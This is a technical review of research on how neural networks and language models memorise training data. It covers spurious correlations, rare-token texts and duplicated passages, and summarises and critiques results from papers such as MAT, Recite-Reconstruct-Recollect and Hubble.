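Bayat and colleagues compared MAT with ordinary training on two image datasets and two text datasets. Waterbirds contains images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains portraits labelled by hair colour, which correlates with gender. On the text datasets, they fine-tuned BERT. For MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. For CivilComments, it classifies whether a comment is toxic. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where each group is a combination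 of label and spurious attribute. "With group labels" means that the researchers used the group labels in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

| Dataset | Type | Ordinary → MAT, with group labels | Ordinary → MAT, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Images | 72.6% → 88.1% | 66.4% → 88.1% |
| CelebA | Images | 47.2% → 90.5% | 54.3% → 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | Text | 67.9% → 74.6% | 67.9% → 73.0% |
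| CivilComments | Text | 69.5% → 74.0% | 67.2% → 68.1% |

The gains were much smaller on text. On CivilComments without group labels, a competing method that used the auxiliary networks to guess the groups scored 72.2%, higher than MAT. Average accuracy often fell, for example from 82.4% to 79.4% on MultiNLI with group labels.

The evidence that MAT works by reducing memorisation comes from Waterbirds. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much each training picture affected the model's prediction for that same picture. After ordinary training, the effect was larger for minority pictures. After MAT, it was smaller overall and similar across groups. They published no such estimates for the text datasets, so the improvement in BERT could have another cause, such as the extra emphasis on difficult examples.

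They also argue that shifting the logits has a more lasting effect than giving minority examples more weight. In a small experiment, shifting changed the solution that training approached, while reweighting changed only the path towards it. However, that shift grew with the size of the model's weights. The shift in MAT is fixed, so its effect could fade if training continued until the logits were very large.

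### Removing most of the majority

Memorising examples does not always harm a model. If the toy dataset keeps its 10 minority examples but only 10 of the 90 majority examples, the background no longer predicts the label. The smallest solution is then u = 0.167 and v = 0, and noise supplies 0.833 of every training margin. The classifier memorises far more of each majority example than before, but it classifies new examples correctly because the only general rule it has learned is the correct one. Bayat and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a regression task with noisy targets used a little example-specific noise to fit the random errors and still learned the true curve.

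Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, remove majority examples from image datasets without knowing which group each picture belongs to. A common way to choose informative training examples is to look for those a model finds hard, such as those with a high loss. But early in training, the loss mainly shows whether the spurious feature fits. In a simplified model, Fazla and Hashemi prove that majority examples start with a below-chance loss and minority examples with an above-chance loss if

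spurious strength × (2 × majority share − 1) > core strength

With a majority share of 0.9, the spurious feature only has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature before an unusual bird on its normal background can look easier to classify than a common bird on the wrong background.

Their method therefore gives each picture two scores, which are its average losses in two networks. These scores substitute for a measure of memorisation and take less compute. The method trains the first network, the biased one, by repeatedly giving more weight to the pictures with the lowest loss. It then trains the second network with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its logits. This is close to MAT, except that the biased network predicts its own training data. To choose a subset, the method first selects pictures with a high loss in the biased network. If the subset is small,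 it then fills the remaining places with pictures from across the range of the second score.

Ordinary training on the selected 10% gave better accuracy on the worst group than training on all the data:

| Image dataset | All the data | Selected 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 62.2% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 1.8% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 66.0% |
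| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.3% | 51.1% |

Much of the gain may come from balancing the groups. Random subsets balanced using the true group labels reached 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars, about the same as the new method. But they did worse on the other two datasets, so the choice of pictures within each group could matter too. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, which is expected if the shortcut had been helping on the majority.

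### A few neurons or the whole network

If a network memorises exceptions separately from its general rule, it might store them in particular neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for such neurons in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on Waterbirds. The "neurons" in this paper are channels, groups of weights that each detect one pattern across the whole image.

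For each group of training pictures, the one, two or three neurons with the largest loss gradient were set to zero. Accuracy on the training pictures changed by up to 11.96 percentage points for minority groups, but by no more than 2.15 points for majority groups. Replacing the neurons' weights with small random values had a similar effect. Accuracy changed less on minority test pictures than on minority training pictures, which suggests that the neurons held information about particular training examples.

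The network's uneven accuracy before the intervention weakens the comparison between groups. It classified about 97% of the majority training pictures correctly, but only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land. Many minority pictures were probably close to the boundary between the classes, where any disturbance can change the prediction. The low accuracy on minority training pictures also means that the network had not memorised all the exceptions, contrary to the toy model's assumption. It had memorised some, since accuracy on both minority groups was about 12 percentage points higher in training than in testing, compared with a difference of less than 1.5 points for the majority.

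You and colleagues then fine-tuned networks to produce similar internal features with and without the most influential 0.01% of neurons. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA with ResNet-50, and by 23.8 and 9.5 points with a small vision transformer. These gains are evidence that the neurons play a role, but they cannot be attributed to the neurons alone, because the procedure also changed the loss function and, in one version, used the pictures with the highest loss to choose the neurons.

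The shortcut itself appears to be spread more widely. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) divided image classifiers into six blocks of layers. It trained some blocks on data with a spurious feature and others on matching data without it, then measured how much each block contributed to errors on clean images. No single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers by losing information about the core feature.

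These findings are compatible, because a network could spread a general rule over many layers and store a few exceptions in a small number of neurons. You and colleagues also found influential neurons in several early layers when they searched one layer at a time. Neither group tested language models.

### Minority examples in pretrained language models

In the toy model with noise, accuracy on new minority examples is zero. After ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on the worst group was 67.9%, about twice what guessing among three answers would give, so it had learned more than the link between negation words and one of the answers. The pretrained image classifiers also scored well above zero on Waterbirds, so the gap between the toy model and real models is not specific to language.

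In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined where such robustness comes from. They fine-tuned models such as BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. On test sentences where the usual shortcuts fail, the pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch because they generalised from a small number of minority examples in the fine-tuning data. When those examples were very scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as the others. Training on related tasks at the same time helped, mainly by improving generalisation from the minority examples.

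The toy model can reproduce this pattern if pretraining has made the core feature easier to use. Suppose the core feature is also scaled by 5, so that it is as strong as the spurious one, and the training set still has 100 examples with the same noise. The margin on new minority examples is then:

| Minority examples in training | Core feature scaled by 1 | Core feature scaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|
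| 10 | −0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −0.89 | 0 |

When the core feature is strong, the classifier can determine which rule to follow from a single minority example. Without any minority examples, it has no basis for choosing, because both features explain the data equally well. Applying this to BERT is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that pretraining acts like a change of scale. The experiments with Qwen3-1.7B fit the same pattern, since contradicting examples usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger.

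### From labels to next-token prediction

Both accounts assume that the model fits every training example exactly. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can come close to this, because the model may go through the same few thousand examples several times. Pretraining usually does not, because the model has many more tokens to predict than weights. OLMo 2 32B, for example, reproduced fewer than 1% of its Wikipedia training passages in the 50-token extraction test. When a model has not learned most of the exceptions, they continue to produce gradients that can still teach it the core feature.

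The core feature also has to determine the label completely. In ordinary text, several different words could often come next, so even a perfect model of the language would have some loss on every passage. A model can reduce this remaining loss on its training data by memorising individual passages, even if it has learned no shortcut. The remaining loss corresponds to the noisy targets in the regression task, where memorisation could be harmless.

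Splitting a text into core feature and noise is harder still, because one passage contains many prediction targets and a token that is noise for one can be the core feature for another. A director's name, for example, is irrelevant to whether a review is positive but highly relevant to predicting the film's title a few words later. The theory also requires the noise in different texts to be independent, but quotations, templates and copied pages repeat the same unusual details.

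The optimiser also differs, because language models usually train with Adam, while the smallest-weight solutions come from gradient descent and the XOR proof covers only plain SGD. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, which could reduce the head start of an easy spurious feature but could also speed up learning from incidental details. Bayat and colleagues used a version of Adam in their BERT experiments, but their theorem does not cover it.

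The XOR result does not depend on repeated examples, so in that respect it is the closer comparison for text that a model sees only once. It suggests that a model would learn rare exceptions to a shortcut late rather than memorise them early. The account by Bayat and colleagues fits better when a model trains repeatedly on the same small set of exceptions, each with enough individual detail to tell it apart.

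## Training texts that are memorised for their rare words

In both mathematical accounts, a good general rule makes memorisation less necessary. But some facts follow no general rule. Nothing in a village's name shows its country, so a model can know the country only if it has stored it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that an accurate model therefore has to memorise rare cases, including many that will never be useful.

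### Why accuracy can require memorising rare cases

Suppose a classifier has to name the country of every place mentioned in a text. It trains on 1,000 mentions and always guesses wrong about places it has not memorised.

| Kind of place | Number of places | Each one's share of mentions | Places seen exactly once | Accuracy gained by memorising them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 4% | 0 | none |
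| Town | 100 | 0.1% | 37 | 3.7 points |
| Village | 10,000 | 0.001% | 99 | 0.1 points |

A place with a share α of all mentions has a probability of n × α × (1 − α)^(n−1) of appearing exactly once among n examples. This is 0.37 for a town and 0.0099 for a village, which gives the 37 towns and 99 villages in the table.

Almost all the benefit comes from the towns. But a town and a village that each appear once look the same in the training data, so the classifier can't memorise only the towns. It has to memorise all 136 places or lose 3.8 percentage points of accuracy.

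Feldman proves a general version. If the frequencies are unknown in advance, a learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ1 for each example that appears once and that the learner fails to fit, where

τ1 = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

The expected frequency of an item that has appeared exactly once is 0.28/n in the example. Feldman calculates 0.47/n for 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of those examples appear only once, and a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy when there are ten classes. If no items have a frequency near 1/n, the loss is negligible.

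The argument also covers some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the learner's best evidence, even though it may be mistaken. But memorising a wrong label does harm when the labels of many similar examples show that it is wrong.

The early evidence came from image classifiers. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can change a model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised images from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar-looking, unusual training and test images in which memorising the training image helped the model classify the test image.

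*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

The main gap in applying the theorem to language models is that it concerns memorising a label rather than a whole text. Knowing which country a village is in could help a model with later texts about the village, but storing a hotel advertisement from there word for word probably would not. Feldman mentions later theoretical work in which accuracy requires storing information about whole examples, but only for certain kinds of data. The theorem also doesn't explain how training would lead a model to memorise what it needs.

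### Rare words and memorised bits

Morris and colleagues found their link between rare words and memorisation in English web text. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens and removed all duplicates, so extra copies could not explain the link. They then scored each sequence d with a version of TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a family of formulas that give rare words more weight:

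TF-IDF(d) = (1/|d|) × Σ log(|D| / tf(w))

The sum runs over the words w in the sequence, |d| is the length of the sequence, tf(w) is how often the word occurs in the whole dataset, and |D| is the size of the dataset. If |D| is a million, a word that occurs 10,000 times contributes 4.6 and a word that occurs once contributes 13.8. A text with nine of the common words and one rare word scores 5.5, and a text with five of each scores 9.2. The score measures how rare the words are in the dataset, whereas the predictor of priming was how surprising they are in context.

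Among sequences with positive unintended memorisation, those with higher TF-IDF scores had more bits memorised. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised sequences contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The sequence with the highest TF-IDF score was a Japanese sentence recommending a hostel to tourists and business travellers. It was the third most memorised, and the model reproduced all of it from a single token.

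Morris and colleagues give two sizes for the training set. They describe the Japanese sentence as one of 260,000 training sequences, but their captions give 2^16, or 65,536. The larger figure fits the rest of the paper better. They describe the model as trained past its capacity, which was about 72 million bits by their estimate of 3.6 bits for each of its 20 million weights. The smaller dataset would contain 4.2 million tokens and could exceed that capacity only if each token took more than 17 bits to store. Even a token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary takes less than 16. With 260,000 sequences, 4.3 bits per token would be enough, which is plausible for English text.

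Although the dataset contained no duplicates, the model saw each sequence many times. The paper's standard schedule was a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 7,900 passes through 260,000 sequences. So the result doesn't show that a model would memorise a Japanese sentence after seeing it once.

The bit measure also allows higher scores for texts with rare words, because a trained model cannot save more bits than the reference model uses to encode the text. If the reference model encodes an English sentence in 200 bits and a Japanese one in 600, a trained model that had stored both perfectly would count as having memorised 200 bits of the first and 600 of the second.

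Reproducing a sentence from its first token alone is more direct evidence that the model has stored it, but the task is easier when that token is rare. In an English dataset, thousands of sequences may begin with "The" but very few with a particular Japanese character, so the first token of the Japanese sentence may have been enough to identify it.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found a similar link using membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. The texts most vulnerable to this test had higher average TF-IDF scores than the least vulnerable ones, and more of them contained a token that stands for unknown text. Vulnerable texts also tended to be longer, but length does not automatically raise a TF-IDF score that is averaged over tokens.

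### Rare tokens as cues to a stored paragraph

A distinctive word could help a model retrieve a text even if the model memorised that text for another reason. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model with public training data. They started with 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens. For 442 of these, the model reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They compared these memorised paragraphs with 12,422 others, for which the model got at most the first 10 tokens right.

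First, they replaced each token of the prefix in turn with a random one and let the model continue. In a paragraph from a newsletter subscription form, replacing "email" made the model reproduce 45 fewer tokens correctly, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. In other paragraphs, replacing any one of a few distinctive tokens had a similar effect, and some of these tokens came very early in the prefix. Most of the altered continuations were still fluent.

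On average, though, replacing a token disrupted memorised paragraphs less than it disrupted other paragraphs, and tokens near the end of the prefix had the largest effect. The paragraphs that depended on one early word were therefore atypical.

Stoehr and colleagues used gradients to find the weights involved in memorisation. They computed how the loss on the last 50 tokens would change with each weight, and recorded the largest gradient in each component of the model. Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected for text the model already predicts well. According to the main text, a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers than for other paragraphs, but one caption gives the opposite result.

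They also computed gradients for a different objective, which raises the loss on a memorised paragraph while keeping the model's predictions for other paragraphs the same. The component that stood out most was part of attention head 2 in layer 1. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current position. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

To check whether the gradients had identified weights that matter, the researchers trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for ten steps. This removed memorised continuations more effectively than training all the weights and changed other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% did not work. But the selected weights could be anywhere in the model, so this test does not isolate the head.

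The third kind of evidence was the head's attention pattern. For each paragraph, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 tokens of the prefix by their frequency in the corpus. They measured how much attention each head gave to each token when the model produced the first new token, and summed the attention by rank. For head 2, the correlation between attention and token frequency was −0.97. In the newsletter paragraph, this head attended to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words.

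They suggest from this that the model may identify a paragraph by a "bag of its rare words" and use those words to look up the stored text. None of the three words is unusual, but few texts contain all of them. If the model uses several words this way, it might still recognise a paragraph when one is missing, which would fit the finding that memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt on average.

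Stoehr and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. A direct test would be to keep a paragraph's rare words but change their order, or to switch off head 2 and see whether the model could still reproduce the paragraph. The correlation of −0.97 comes from all paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorised, so the head seems to attend to rare tokens in any text. Another method, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, pointed to different components.

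"Rare" also has a weaker meaning here, because the ranking compares each token only with others in the same prefix. The memorised paragraphs shown in the paper are mostly standard text that many pages share, such as newsletter forms, a baseball trademark notice and code for web menus. One paragraph in the full set occurs 40,382 times in the training data. Repetition may explain why the model stored such texts, while the less common words help it retrieve them.

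### Text that the model expects only after its own prefix

The number of distinctive texts among a model's memorised sequences depends on how many predictable continuations the measure excludes. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a measure that compares a continuation's probability in its original context with its probability elsewhere. A training text with prefix p and continuation s counts as memorised if

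P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s) is the average probability of s after random prefixes from the training data. The main experiments used 5,000 prefixes. The threshold m was 0.01 for 4-token continuations and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. Tiwari and colleagues set n to the average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

Suppose a model gives both "United States of America" and a product code a probability of 0.05 after their original prefixes. After random prefixes, the average probability is 0.005 for the country's name and 0.00005 for the code. The original prefix makes the name 10 times as likely and the code 1,000 times as likely, so the code is much more closely tied to its prefix.

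The measure requires no retraining, unlike counterfactual memorisation. To compare the two, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without each of 50 sequences from Wikipedia text. Scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.71. They also tested OPT and Llama, two families of pretrained language models. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the probability threshold failed the second condition. The share was highest for names of people, places and organisations. Even among sequences that occurred only once in the training data, about 40% of those that met the threshold had common continuations.

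The highest-scoring long sequences contained heavy formatting, web addresses or non-English characters, or dealt with specialised topics. Examples include a list of links to research papers, Japanese subtitles written as character codes, and records from a social-media database. The high-scoring short sequences included a product number and the name of an obscure club. A web search for the highest-scoring short sequence found only one page, which contained the training text itself.

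These examples support the idea that models memorise distinctive text, but the ratio partly favours such text by design. Random prefixes are mostly ordinary prose, and Japanese text or a web address is very unlikely to follow ordinary prose. A model that knew Japanese well could therefore give a Japanese sentence a high ratio without having memorised it. The first condition limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because code and data files can be easy to predict from their own prefixes. The highest-scoring texts also included standard terms and conditions that appear many times on the web, so a high ratio does not always mean a text is rare.

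### Common tokens and lower loss

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise than rare ones. They varied how strongly training pushes a model to predict its training text with confidence. Their loss is

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the logits by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Training is ordinary at α = 0, and higher values of α favour memorisation more strongly.

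They divided sequences from the training corpus of GPT-2 Small into three equal groups by the average frequency of their tokens. They then gave the model 32 tokens of each sequence and measured its loss on the next 16:

| Tokens in the sequence | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Intermediate | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

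Zhang and Emami treat a lower loss as stronger memorisation, and by that standard the rare group is memorised least. However, the intermediate group has the lowest loss, so memorisation does not rise steadily with frequency even on this measure.

Rare tokens are usually harder to predict even in unseen text, so a higher loss on them doesn't show that the model memorised them less. The reduction in loss is more informative, and it was largest for the rare group, at 19% compared with 16% for the common group. Relative to the ordinary model, the extra pressure saved about 10.2 bits per rare sequence and 7.5 per common one, which agrees with the TF-IDF result. The comparison is rough because the ordinary model trained on the same text. There is also no matching figure for unseen sequences with rare tokens, so better prediction in general could account for part of the reduction.

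In the artificial language that Ghosh and colleagues used, the order of frequent and rare strings also depended on the measure. The type of measure can therefore explain why *Memory Dial* appears to contradict Morris and colleagues.

### Diffusion models that memorise common parts first

Experiments with diffusion models are harder to reconcile with the idea that models memorise distinctive examples first. A diffusion model learns to restore examples that have been corrupted with noise. It generates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step, working on all positions at once instead of predicting one token after another.

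In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) asked whether models first memorise rare examples or examples with common features, or whether rarity makes no difference. They trained models on strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar expands one symbol into two, then each of those into two more, until the string has 16 symbols. Every symbol has four possible expansions.

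At one level of the grammar, some expansions were more likely than others, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12 in one version. If a string involves two choices at that level, the most common pair of expansions has a probability of 0.48² ≈ 0.23 and the rarest 0.12² ≈ 0.014, a sixteenfold difference. The training set contained 20,000 different strings out of about 6.4 billion possible, so a model would seldom reproduce a training string by chance.

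At each checkpoint, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, strings made of common expansions appeared earlier. They also measured how often the models copied half-strings of 8 symbols:

λ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The observed share is the fraction of generated half-strings that also occur in the training data, and the expected share is the fraction that would occur there if the model followed the grammar without copying. If the expected share is 20% and the observed share is 60%, λ is 0.5. λ rose before the models began to copy whole strings, and rose fastest for the most common expansions. Around the start of memorisation, the models also produced too many common expansions and too few rare ones.

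Common strings lacked an advantage only when the uneven probabilities applied to the first expansion, from which the whole string develops. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been too small to detect, or that diffusion models do not represent this top level of the grammar.

They repeated the test with 10,000 portraits of celebrities, using 40 labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick" to estimate how common each combination of features was. The models again reproduced images with common combinations earlier than those with rare ones. Before copying became widespread, their output shifted towards more common features, as it had with the strings.

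### Where the disagreement comes from

The training regime does not easily explain the difference between these results and those of Morris and colleagues. Both groups trained their models for many passes over small datasets without duplicates. The language model had too little capacity to memorise all its data, whereas the largest diffusion model could memorise almost everything. But limited capacity did not make diffusion models favour rare strings. The smallest one favoured the most common parts even more strongly, and copies made up barely 10% of its output even after 100,000 passes.

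Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a string first appeared, while Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a trained model held. This difference could matter because a model might memorise a rare text late and still end up storing more bits of it.

The diffusion models also generated strings without a prompt, whereas extraction tests on language models give the model the beginning of a text. A model that has learned mostly English will rarely start a sentence in Japanese unprompted, so a memorised Japanese sentence would seldom appear in random samples. The same model might still reproduce that sentence every time it is given the first token. Prompted and unprompted tests could therefore rank the same texts in opposite orders, even within one model.

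The two experiments also involve different kinds of rarity. The artificial grammar uses only six symbols at each level, so even its rarest strings are unusual combinations of common symbols. None contains a symbol that could identify a text by itself, as a Japanese character could in an English dataset. The grammar experiments therefore do not test whether a rare token makes a text easier to memorise or retrieve.

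Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues say they do not know whether next-token models behave in the same way. Training a language model on the same strings, with a unique symbol added to some of them, would distinguish between the possible explanations. Researchers could then measure memorised bits, continuations from a prefix and unprompted copies for every string.

Frequency also matters in the diffusion result, even though every training string was unique. Each of the 20,000 strings has two halves, and the common halves recur in many strings. Removing duplicate texts would not remove these repeated halves.

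## Training texts that are memorised through repetition

Research on repetition in language models has mostly studied whole passages rather than recurring parts. Its basic finding is that the more copies of a passage the training data contain, the more often a model can reproduce it.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how repetition affects memorisation in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. They grouped passages from the Pile by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 passages for each group. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages that a model could complete word for word by about the same number of percentage points. The share rose in the same way with model size and prompt length, and a model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points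 more of the passages. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the passages from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% from a prompt of 450.

Heavily duplicated passages were far more common in this sample than in the Pile itself. In a random sample, the same model completed about 7% of passages even with a prompt of 950 tokens. GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, completed 2%.

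Some passages did not follow the trend. The largest model reproduced a few that occurred only two or three times, mostly ones that were easy to complete, such as code that lists numbered names in order. One began with the name of a consulting firm and ended with an equal-opportunity statement like those many employers use. The model also failed to exactly reproduce some passages with thousands of copies. It did not reproduce an advertisement for dumpster hire that occurred 5,652 times, and it reproduced a software licence correctly except for the placement of the comment marks.

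Texts like these exist in many slightly different versions, so a model can continue one version with the wording of another. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data.

The effect of repetition can also be confused with the effect of how easy a text is to memorise. T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words, memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196 copies. The first group consisted mainly of blank space.

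### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* turns these differences into a classification. It covers the Pythia models, whose training data are public, and counts a sequence as memorised if the model produces 32 tokens exactly after a prompt of 32. There are three categories:

- Recitation covers continuations that occur more than five times in the training data, such as licences, Bible verses and web-page code.
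- Reconstruction covers less frequent sequences that repeat a phrase or count upwards, such as "181 182 183". A model can continue these without having seen them.
- Recollection covers everything else that the model reproduces.

The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, memorised about 1.87 million sequences. By the counts in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, 83.7% of these were recited, 2.9% reconstructed and 13.3% recollected. In the smallest model, only 4.5% were recollected, so rare text makes up a larger share of what larger models memorise. The paper prints different percentages beside the largest model's counts, and these seem to be wrong. They are the only evidence for its claim that reconstruction jumps late in training. In the counts, reconstruction's share stays at about 3%.

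The paper then fitted a separate logistic regression for each category to estimate how each property of a text changes the odds of memorisation. Among texts with five copies or fewer, each extra copy made recollection more likely, and rare tokens in the continuation made it less likely. Beyond five copies, extra copies made little difference. A predictable continuation was associated with memorisation in all three categories.

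A word-for-word test requires every token of the continuation to be the most probable one, and rare tokens make that harder. The result for rare tokens therefore need not conflict with the evidence that models memorise texts for their rare words. Unusual text in the prompt can help. Recollected texts tended to follow unpredictable prompts, perhaps because such a prompt occurs before only one continuation and so identifies it. The paper is inconsistent about recited texts, which its introduction links to predictable prompts and its results section links to unpredictable ones.

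Carlini and colleagues saw extraction rise up to hundreds of copies, so the claim that copies hardly matter beyond five also needs care. A likely reason for the difference is that the regression also includes the trained model's perplexity on the text. Repetition lowers perplexity, so once the regression accounts for perplexity, the number of copies explains little more.

### Why repeated texts need their repetitions

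If a model can recollect some texts after a handful of appearances, it is not obvious why others should need dozens. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the answer in individual training updates. They split the effect of an update on the loss for a text x into three factors:

change in loss on x = − sensitivity × magnitude × alignment

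Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on x changes when the weights move. Magnitude is how far the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss on x fastest. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a text has a sensitivity of 2, and training on it once produces an update of magnitude 0.01 with an alignment of 0.3. The loss on the text falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006. A later batch of unrelated text produces a larger update of magnitude 0.05 with an alignment of −0.002. This raises the loss on the original text by 0.0002, so 30 such batches undo the reduction. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a very slight misalignment, repeated over enough batches, can erase what the model learned from a text.

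Eichin and colleagues compared four groups of 32 sequences each. Two groups were memorised, and the other two were controls that the model had not memorised. The figures are for the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, over most of its training:

| Group | Copies | Alignment with the text's own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and increasingly so |
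| Recollected | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Around 0 |
| Control, duplicated | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Around 0 |
| Control, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Around 0 |

Both kinds of memorised text gain more than the controls from their own appearances in training. Recited and recollected texts differ in the last column. Other training data and weight decay keep pushing the weights away from what the model has stored about a recited text, most strongly in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited texts need many copies to offset this, while recollected texts depend on directions in the weights that other updates barely affect.

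The alignments come from simulated updates. Pythia's published checkpoints do not include the running averages that Adam keeps, so Eichin and colleagues added the 128 sequences to a fresh batch at each checkpoint and calculated what an update would have done. They estimated the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences and left out the average of past gradients. With only 32 sequences in each group, a few unusual texts could also shift a group's average.

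Repetition may partly cause the negative alignment, as well as being needed because of it. If frequent copies keep the loss on a text far below the level that the rest of the data would support, training on the rest will tend to raise it again. However, duplication alone doesn't produce this effect, because the duplicated controls do not show it.

The explanation for recollected texts is less secure. Their loss fell below that of the controls after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. A text with five copies or fewer, spread evenly through the data, would have had at most about a 5% chance of appearing by then. Most of these texts were therefore easier to predict before the model had seen them, probably because it had seen something similar. The recollected examples in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* fit this explanation, since many are Bible verses and court rulings that exist in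 several translations or with different numbering. The model may retain recollected texts because it also trains on related texts, rather than because training on other texts interferes little with them. An average alignment near zero does not rule this out, because the controls have it too, and the model learned to predict them largely from other text.

The three factors carry some information beyond the loss. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss correctly classified 108 of the 128 sequences as memorised or not. Adding sensitivity, magnitude and the alignments raised this to 116. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, the number rose from 99 to 113.

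Eichin and colleagues also set to zero the weights that had contributed most to memorisation. Doing this to about two in every 100,000 of the internal weights stopped the 1-billion-weight model from reproducing any of the memorised sequences, with little effect on the controls. Switching off a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable, but it also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. This resembles the single head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo 125M. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

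### Passages planted at known frequencies

In natural data, frequent passages also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how predictable they are, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The texts were book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They removed documents that already contained these texts from a corpus of English web text, inserted the copies, and trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

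Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer. The number needed also depended on how memorisation was measured. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a lower loss on Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but word-for-word extraction only became detectable at 16. With 16 copies of a biography, someone who already knew most of its facts could recover the missing one from the model almost every time, while someone who knew only the person's name did much worse. Even a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

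On nearly every task, the same number of copies had less effect in the corpus of 500 billion tokens than in the corpus of 100 billion, so the number of copies alone does not determine the effect. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, but their comparison does not establish that texts with the same relative frequency are memorised equally. The closest test would compare 4 copies in the smaller corpus with 16 in the larger one, which is 4 versus 3.2 copies per 100 billion tokens.

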